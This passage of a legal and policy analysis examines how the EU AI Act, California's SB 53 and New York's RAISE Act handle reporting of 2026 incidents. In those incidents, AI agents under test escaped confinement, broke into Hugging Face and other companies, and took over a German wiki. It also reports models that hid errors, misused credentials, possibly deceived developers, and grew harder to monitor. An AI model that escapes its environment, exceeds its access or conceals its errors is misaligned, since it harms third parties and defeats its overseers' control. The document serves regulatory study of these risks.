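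The AI Office can also get information from sources other than the providers. According to the European Commission, people who work with a provider can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain through a separate channel. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. MLex (2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies around the world received one. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the journalist Soares (2026) lists the topics as protecting models from security threats, allowing independent external testing, and monitoring models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models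 run in environments they cannot break out of. Separately, the AI Office pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

Only the security topic has a clear basis in the wording of Article 55, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside testers or monitoring after release. Both are in recital 114 and the Code. The AI Office may still ask about them, because the answers help it judge whether a provider has assessed and reduced its risks. But a provider that had read only the articles would not have expected two of the three topics.

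Mätzler reports that the requests to providers of models with systemic risk included additional questions on Article 55. He does not report separate questions for companies that had refused to sign the Code, although the Commission had warned in 2025 that these companies might receive more requests. Some recipients must not have signed the Code, since the Commission listed only 22 signatories in September.

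According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to have complied "with its three chapters another way". The Act requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which is slightly different. His wording suggests that the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it.

### What the companies disclosed, and to whom

| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the Commission received |
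|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | An incident report |
| Anthropic models under test reached three organisations | Anthropic, in July | Notice before publication |
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
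| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, in May | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| A Google Gemini model under test reached three companies | Google on 18 September | No report made public |

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an unnamed official who said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public. The evidence is better for OpenAI, because Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that the company notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident.

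It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Perhaps OpenAI sent a document that the Commission did not regard as a formal report under Article 55, but neither has said so. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether it came "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly.

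The Commission was clearer about RubyGems. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Soares says the Act required a report, which goes further than the Commission's statement that none had been filed. Whether OpenAI had to file one depends on how serious the incident was, and the facts were in dispute.

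OpenAI handled Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as a case of "misalignment", its term for models acting in ways nobody intended, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) quotes a company statement that "we and the larger AI community" had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework and six more cases. Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six cases involved unreleased models and included hiding errors and misusing credentials.

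The company was right that the law had no category for such cases, but it published its framework only after outsiders had exposed two incidents and the Commission had warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box".

### Which incidents a provider has to report

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not require future incidents to be reported.

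DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined. The definition, which it quotes from Article 3(49), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, so the duty to report depends on the harm that results and not on how badly the developer lost control. If two models escaped from the same test in the same way and only one did serious harm, the developer would have to report only that one.

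Even the Hugging Face incident does not clearly fit the definition. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury, which makes "serious harm to property" arguable at best. If the intrusion exposed personal data, the Commission could instead rely on a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The incident fits most easily as a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that only the Code includes. OpenAI had therefore promised to report such a breach, but a company outside the Code would not have.

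The case for a duty to report is even weaker for the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, applies the definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no evident breach of fundamental-rights law and nothing close to serious harm to property. About 18,000 posts on an abandoned website are embarrassing for a developer and something a regulator would want to know about, but they are not obviously a serious incident.

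Hennis also found that part of the Code does cover such events. Three of its measures require signatories to consider "near misses", which the Act does not mention, when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework or update a model report. The AI Office receives model reports, so it could learn about a harmless escape from one, though later and in less detail than from an incident report. The provider would have to notice the escape first. The Code suggests monitoring public forums for signs of misuse, yet outside researchers found the wiki before OpenAI said anything about it.

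The European Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But if a provider loses control of a model and nobody suffers serious harm, Article 55 might not require the provider to report it.

### Does the Act apply to a model still in testing?

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Critics reply that the Act regulates products, so a model that its developer never releases is outside it. Each side relies on several texts, and they do not all have the same force:

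| Argument | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| The duties cover the whole lifecycle | Recital 114 and the Commission's 2025 guidelines | No |
| Providers must deal with risks that stem from a model's development | Article 55(1)(b) | Yes |
| Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market | Recital 97 and the 2025 guidelines | No |
| The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release | Article 2(8), with recital 25 | The article only |
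| A model used for research before release is not a "general-purpose AI model" | Article 3(63) | Yes |
| Only a company that places a model on the market, or has one developed and does so, is its provider | Article 3(3) | Yes |

The Act's articles support the critics' reading more strongly. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, combines the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market, and concludes that all the duties presuppose a release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reaches the same conclusion from Article 2(8). The word "lifecycle" in recital 114 carries little weight against these articles under the *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* rule.

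The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market even if nobody sells it, and that it would assess each incident separately. Eliška Andrš similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

This argument comes from recital 97, which says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the guidelines treat internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. Under the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

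The next sentence of the recital, however, excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. The Commission would be using one part of a recital against another, as both sides did with the recital on identifiable people in *EDPS v SRB*. Article 3 also defines placing on the market as making a model available for the first time in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use. A developer does not supply a model to anyone by testing it on its own computers.

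Recital 97 could still help courts with mixed use. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for" research before release but does not address models that the developer also uses for other work. The recital limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research. If a developer both tests an unreleased model and uses it for customer support, a court could follow the recital and deny the exclusion without contradicting the article.

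The Commission could also argue that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that a model that reaches another company's systems is certainly in the real world. According to MLex, it is unclear how the provision applies to an escape. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, which hardly describes an escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is persuasive as policy, and *Sturgeon* shows that the Court of Justice sometimes gives priority to a law's purpose, though the articles in that case left more room for interpretation.

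Applied to four situations, the recital test gives these probable results:

| Situation | Do the systemic-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer runs further tests on a model it has already released in the EU | Yes, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release |
| The model is in testing and the developer releases it later | At release, yes; for an incident during the tests, uncertain |
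| The developer never releases the model but uses it for essential parts of a service | Uncertain; recital 97 could tip the balance |
| The developer only tests the model and never releases it | Probably not |

The second situation is uncertain because providers are expected to begin some work before release under Articles 52 and 55. This is better support for a duty to assess risks before release than for a duty to report an incident immediately.

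The Hugging Face incident belongs partly in the first row. OpenAI attributed it to two models, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. OpenAI said that the other, an internal research model, was chiefly responsible. Küsters therefore goes too far in placing the whole incident outside the reporting duty, but a future incident that involved only the research model would probably be outside it. (A developer that builds its research models on a released one may also have fewer unreleased models than it thinks, because the guidelines treat later versions as the same model.)

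The dispute has divided people who broadly support the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, asked the Commission to clarify its reading soon and told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption is that broad. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations, told Soares that the powers already exist and the AI Office needs political backing and staff.

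### Questions, but no fines

On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, had told MLex a few days earlier that the AI Office cannot restrict a model from the European market. He was wrong about the text of Article 93, but his doubt about the practical effect is reasonable, since withdrawing a model has little effect if it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a provider has fixed the problem.

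Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that article, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the same three topics without naming any company.

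By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission asked these questions without first settling whether the Act covers models in testing. A provider could object that a question is outside the Act, but it would risk a fine for failing to supply information and would look as if it had something to hide.

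Uuk's newsletter of 24 November records no fine, formal finding of non-compliance or court ruling on these duties. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check what providers declare about themselves, since the strictest duties depend largely on those declarations. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

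Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers. CNIL took nearly eight months to fine Google under the GDPR, and that was fast. The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents also all began before 2 August, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A provider would call a fine for that period retroactive. The Commission could not fully answer that objection by citing *Dansk Rørindustri*, because in that case it already had the power to fine when the cartel was operating. It would have a stronger case if it fined a company for still not having reported an incident after August.

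A fine would also be the most likely way to get a court ruling on unreleased models, because the company could challenge it in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. No judge has to decide what recital 97 means as long as the AI Office only asks questions and the companies answer them.

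## Lessons for laws that require frontier AI developers to disclose

California's law settles the question that the EU left to recital 97. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers also have to explain how they manage the risks of using such models internally. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's unreleased model helped to break into Hugging Face, the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. It was therefore fairly clear that California's duty to report did not cover the incident, while it was uncertain whether the EU's did.

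New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### Where each duty gets its content

The EU's AI Act requires providers to manage systemic risk, but most of the documents that show how they do so come from the voluntary Code of Practice. California and New York require such documents by statute and leave much of the content to the developer. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

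| Duty | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Voluntary code | Statute lists ten topics; the developer's own document supplies the content | As in California, plus any rules from the regulator |
| Model report | Voluntary code | Statute lists the headings; the developer's framework determines the assessments | As in California, plus any rules |
| Incident report | Statute for the duty and definition; voluntary code for the deadlines | Statute | Statute, plus any rules |
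| Training-data summary | Statute for the duty; official template for the content | Not in SB 53; a separate state law requires documentation | Not in the RAISE Act |

The deadlines and penalties differ more than the documents do:

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Model report | To the AI Office before release, for signatories | To the public by the time of release | To the public by the time of release |
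| Incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion, the maximum EU penalty is 600 million. California would have to prove several hundred separate violations to reach a similar sum.

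SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. A Commission guideline may well put more pressure on a developer than a legal duty with no penalty, even though the guideline binds no company.

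### Answerable for one's own framework

The American laws make a company's own safety policy legally binding. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to do so. Davis Polk describes the same duty in New York. By publishing a framework, a developer in California limits its own freedom, much as the Commission in *Dansk Rørindustri* limited its own discretion by publishing rules on fines.

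California is stricter than the EU when companies break their commitments. A developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53, whereas a signatory that ignores a commitment in the Code has not necessarily infringed the AI Act. But California is much less demanding about what companies must commit to. A California State Assembly analysis notes that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and that the disclosures don't have to meet any particular standards.

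A developer that promises four weeks of testing by outside experts for each new model risks a penalty if it stops after two. A competitor that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never commissions any has done less, but the Attorney General would struggle to show a violation. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its next framework vaguer.

California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the justification. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies, warned that many developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments. Under SB 53, they now have to publish the change if the commitment was in their framework.

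In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group understood the company's framework to require extra safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. A judge in such a case would have to interpret a rule that the defendant wrote. Contract law often resolves ambiguity against the drafter, but SB 53 does not say whether courts should treat a framework like a contract.

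The state's lawsuit over Hugging Face takes a different approach. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). These are allegations in a case that was only three weeks old in early December.

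The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and caps the penalty at $1 million. The state may have chosen older, more general laws because they were more useful to it.

### How much developers disclose

Researchers measured disclosure before SB 53 took effect, so their results can serve only as a baseline for these laws. The 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University and other institutions, scored developers on 100 indicators, including what they reveal about training data, computation and the use of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, probably in part because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies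 such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score is good evidence that fuller disclosure is possible, though IBM doesn't build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets to protect.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, the kind of document that SB 53 now enforces, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The criteria go well beyond any statute, so a low score is not a breach, but it does suggest that a developer bound by its own framework might have little to comply with.

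Neither study could check whether the companies told the truth. A disclosure can also be accurate and still hide an important choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to carry out a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a number that looks much safer. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which providers make such judgements, so that it can compare their answers while leaving them free to choose.

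### What the statute itself should settle

Legislators should establish a duty in an article. The EU legislature mentioned an explanation of automated decisions only in recital 71 of the GDPR, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that people had a right to one until *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, nearly nine years after the GDPR's adoption.

The trigger belongs there too, and the Hugging Face incident shows how a legislature can define it badly. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test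 designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face case. They thought OpenAI's models might have deceived the company, or might only have used every means available to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, so it probably did not count as one designed to elicit deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited. They also objected to the rule's structure, because a regulator often needs the report to find out whether the conditions are met. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

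The opening of SB 53 suggests a broader reporting duty than the law imposes. Its 16 legislative findings, which closely resemble EU recitals, name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as dangers and call timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the definition of a reportable incident mostly requires that somebody has been hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

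The statute should also name the recipient of a disclosure. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators. There may be good reasons to leave them out, but because the statute lists the recipients, employees can check whether a disclosure is protected before they make it.

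### Terms for the guidance

Formats and test methods change too quickly to be fixed in a statute. The EU's template for training-data summaries shows that an official document can set a format with full legal force if an article of the law refers to it. Such documents need dates because they can become outdated. Google, for example, relied on an old CNIL recommendation on cookies that the GDPR had overtaken. A disclosure law could require the regulator to review each guideline every year and to judge a developer by the version in force when the developer acted. California's SB 53 has a weaker process for updating its definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them.

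A law should also state what a company gains by following guidance and what happens if it refuses. Martino Lena writes that providers sign the EU's Code to create a presumption of compliance, but signing does not create one. A specialist's error on this point lends some support to Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty when it refused to sign. SB 53's incident rules are a better model. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer that declares it will follow the document counts as compliant as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it falls short. Any other developer stays under the ordinary rules, with no hidden disadvantage for refusing.

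Companies and others affected by a guideline need an early way to challenge it. French trade associations had CNIL's ban on cookie walls annulled nine months after they sued, while the Dutch tennis association waited nearly five years for a ruling that the Dutch regulator had misread "legitimate interests". A disclosure law could let developers and other affected groups, such as publishers, ask a court to review a guideline within a few months of publication. The law should also let a company raise the same objection later in its defence, because a start-up that enters the market in 2028 could not have met the deadline for challenging a guideline published in 2026.

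Under *Dansk Rørindustri* the Commission must justify departing from its own guidelines, but in *Expedia* the Court let a national authority disregard a Commission notice. The American states could easily have the same problem of one regulator's guidance not binding another. California's Attorney General and New York's financial regulator will enforce nearly identical wording, and a developer will probably write one framework for both. If New York issues guidance on what an adequate framework contains, California is free to disagree. If California had to publish its reasons, the disagreement would remain, but the developer would know whether to change its framework or argue about the law.

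### Redrafting a duty to report incidents

A simplified version of the EU's duty reads:

> A developer must report serious incidents to the regulator without undue delay.

The following text would replace it:

> 1. A developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one of its frontier models, released or not, has (a) entered another party's computer system or bypassed a security control on it without permission, (b) left an environment meant to confine it, or (c) contributed to a death or serious injury.
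> 2. The same applies if somebody obtains a frontier model's weights without permission.
> 3. Paragraphs 1(a), 1(b) and 2 apply even if no harm results. Paragraph 1 also applies during tests.
> 4. The notice must state the date, the model, any affected party and whether the activity is continuing. A full report must follow within 30 days, in the format in force on the date of the notice.
> 5. The regulator may exempt minor events by rule, giving reasons. It may not add events.

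Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division between a short notice and a later report, because engineers should spend the first days stopping the incident. The redraft gives these results for four events:

| Event | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unclear whether it was "serious" and whether tests count | Reportable |
| Theft of weights, no harm yet | Probably not "serious" without a definition that includes it | Reportable |
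| The German wiki | Probably not "serious" | Reportable if the agents bypassed a control or were meant to be confined; otherwise open to dispute |
| RubyGems | Depends on disputed facts | Still depends on them; a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is not covered |

The new text removes the arguments about how much harm is enough, whether an unreleased model counts, and how long an "undue" delay is. People could still dispute what counts as permission, because an AI agent arguably has permission to post on a wiki that is open to anyone. The text also doesn't specify its geographic scope, so a European legislature would have to decide whether a developer in California must report an escape that affected only a server in Japan.

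The hardest remaining problem is that the deadline depends on when the developer learns of an incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Under the redraft, OpenAI's 72 hours would start then, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. The legislature could start the clock when a developer "should have known", but then every late report would lead to a dispute over how much monitoring is reasonable. A separate duty to monitor test environments would probably work better.

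OpenAI's practice suggests that a disclosure trigger that doesn't require harm would not flood the regulator with notices, though companies may object that it would. Duball reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties, using criteria that included whether a model had bypassed their security controls. A regulator can read 100 short notices, and paragraph 5 lets it drop the trivial kinds once it understands them.

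### Flexible guidance or binding text

SB 53 provides a good argument against putting much in a statute. The legislature fixed the definition of an incident in September 2025, and within a year that definition had failed to cover the best-known AI incident so far. The Office of Emergency Services could not widen it. Legislators rarely have the technical knowledge to foresee such cases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that acting early can entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. A mistake in a statute can also spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, and Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define incidents exactly as California does.

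These arguments favor rules that are quick to change, and such rules can still be binding. New York's regulator, for example, can adopt binding rules without a new statute. The redraft applies the same idea by making the trigger broad and letting the regulator narrow it. If the regulator is slow to do so, companies file some unnecessary notices, whereas a narrow trigger would keep incidents hidden until the legislature widened it.

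Binding text also treats competitors alike. The EU Code's signatories have fixed deadlines for reporting an incident, while Meta, which refused to sign, can argue about what counts as "undue delay". A legislature also answers to voters for what it enacts. The White House's safety framework, which several developers accepted in the autumn of 2026, is non-binding. Duball cites reporting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a preliminary version. OpenAI's Chris Lehane conceded that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

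Amending a statute is not always slow, either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum that criticised broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendment took three months, far less than the Dutch tennis association needed to correct one sentence of guidance. But it was unusually easy, because Hochul had made the changes a condition of signing the original, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

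Binding text seems better suited to setting out who must report what, when and to whom, since these rules depend little on the latest testing technique, while guidance seems better suited to explaining how to run an evaluation or describe its results.

### Where GDPR experience may not carry over

The GDPR applies to millions of organisations, most of which never hear from a regulator. The AI Office sent its first requests to just over 30 companies and can talk to all of them regularly. Parrillo's American interviews suggest that continuous supervision makes companies more willing to follow guidance, so AI developers, unlike French websites, might follow it without seeing a fine first. The early evidence is mixed. Most large developers signed the Code, but OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems a week after researchers exposed it.

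Close contact also carries a risk, because a regulator that depends on a few companies for its technical knowledge may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The EU's taskforce of signatories excludes the campaigners who might object. Under the GDPR, other national authorities could object to a draft decision they considered too weak, as they did over WhatsApp. No other authority can correct the AI Office in this way if it is too lenient with a provider of general-purpose models.

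Describing safeguards in detail is also riskier than rewriting a privacy notice, which is cheap and which companies did within weeks. The details may help attackers or competitors, so developers have a legitimate reason to say less. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents for such reasons if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text helps only if someone with the authority to read it asks for it.

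Outsiders also have less evidence to examine. Campaigners and researchers found so many cookie banner violations because anyone can open a website and see that its banner has no "reject" button. Nobody outside a developer can inspect an unreleased model this way. Researchers discovered the German wiki because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public site, but they can't see misbehavior that stays entirely within a developer's own network.
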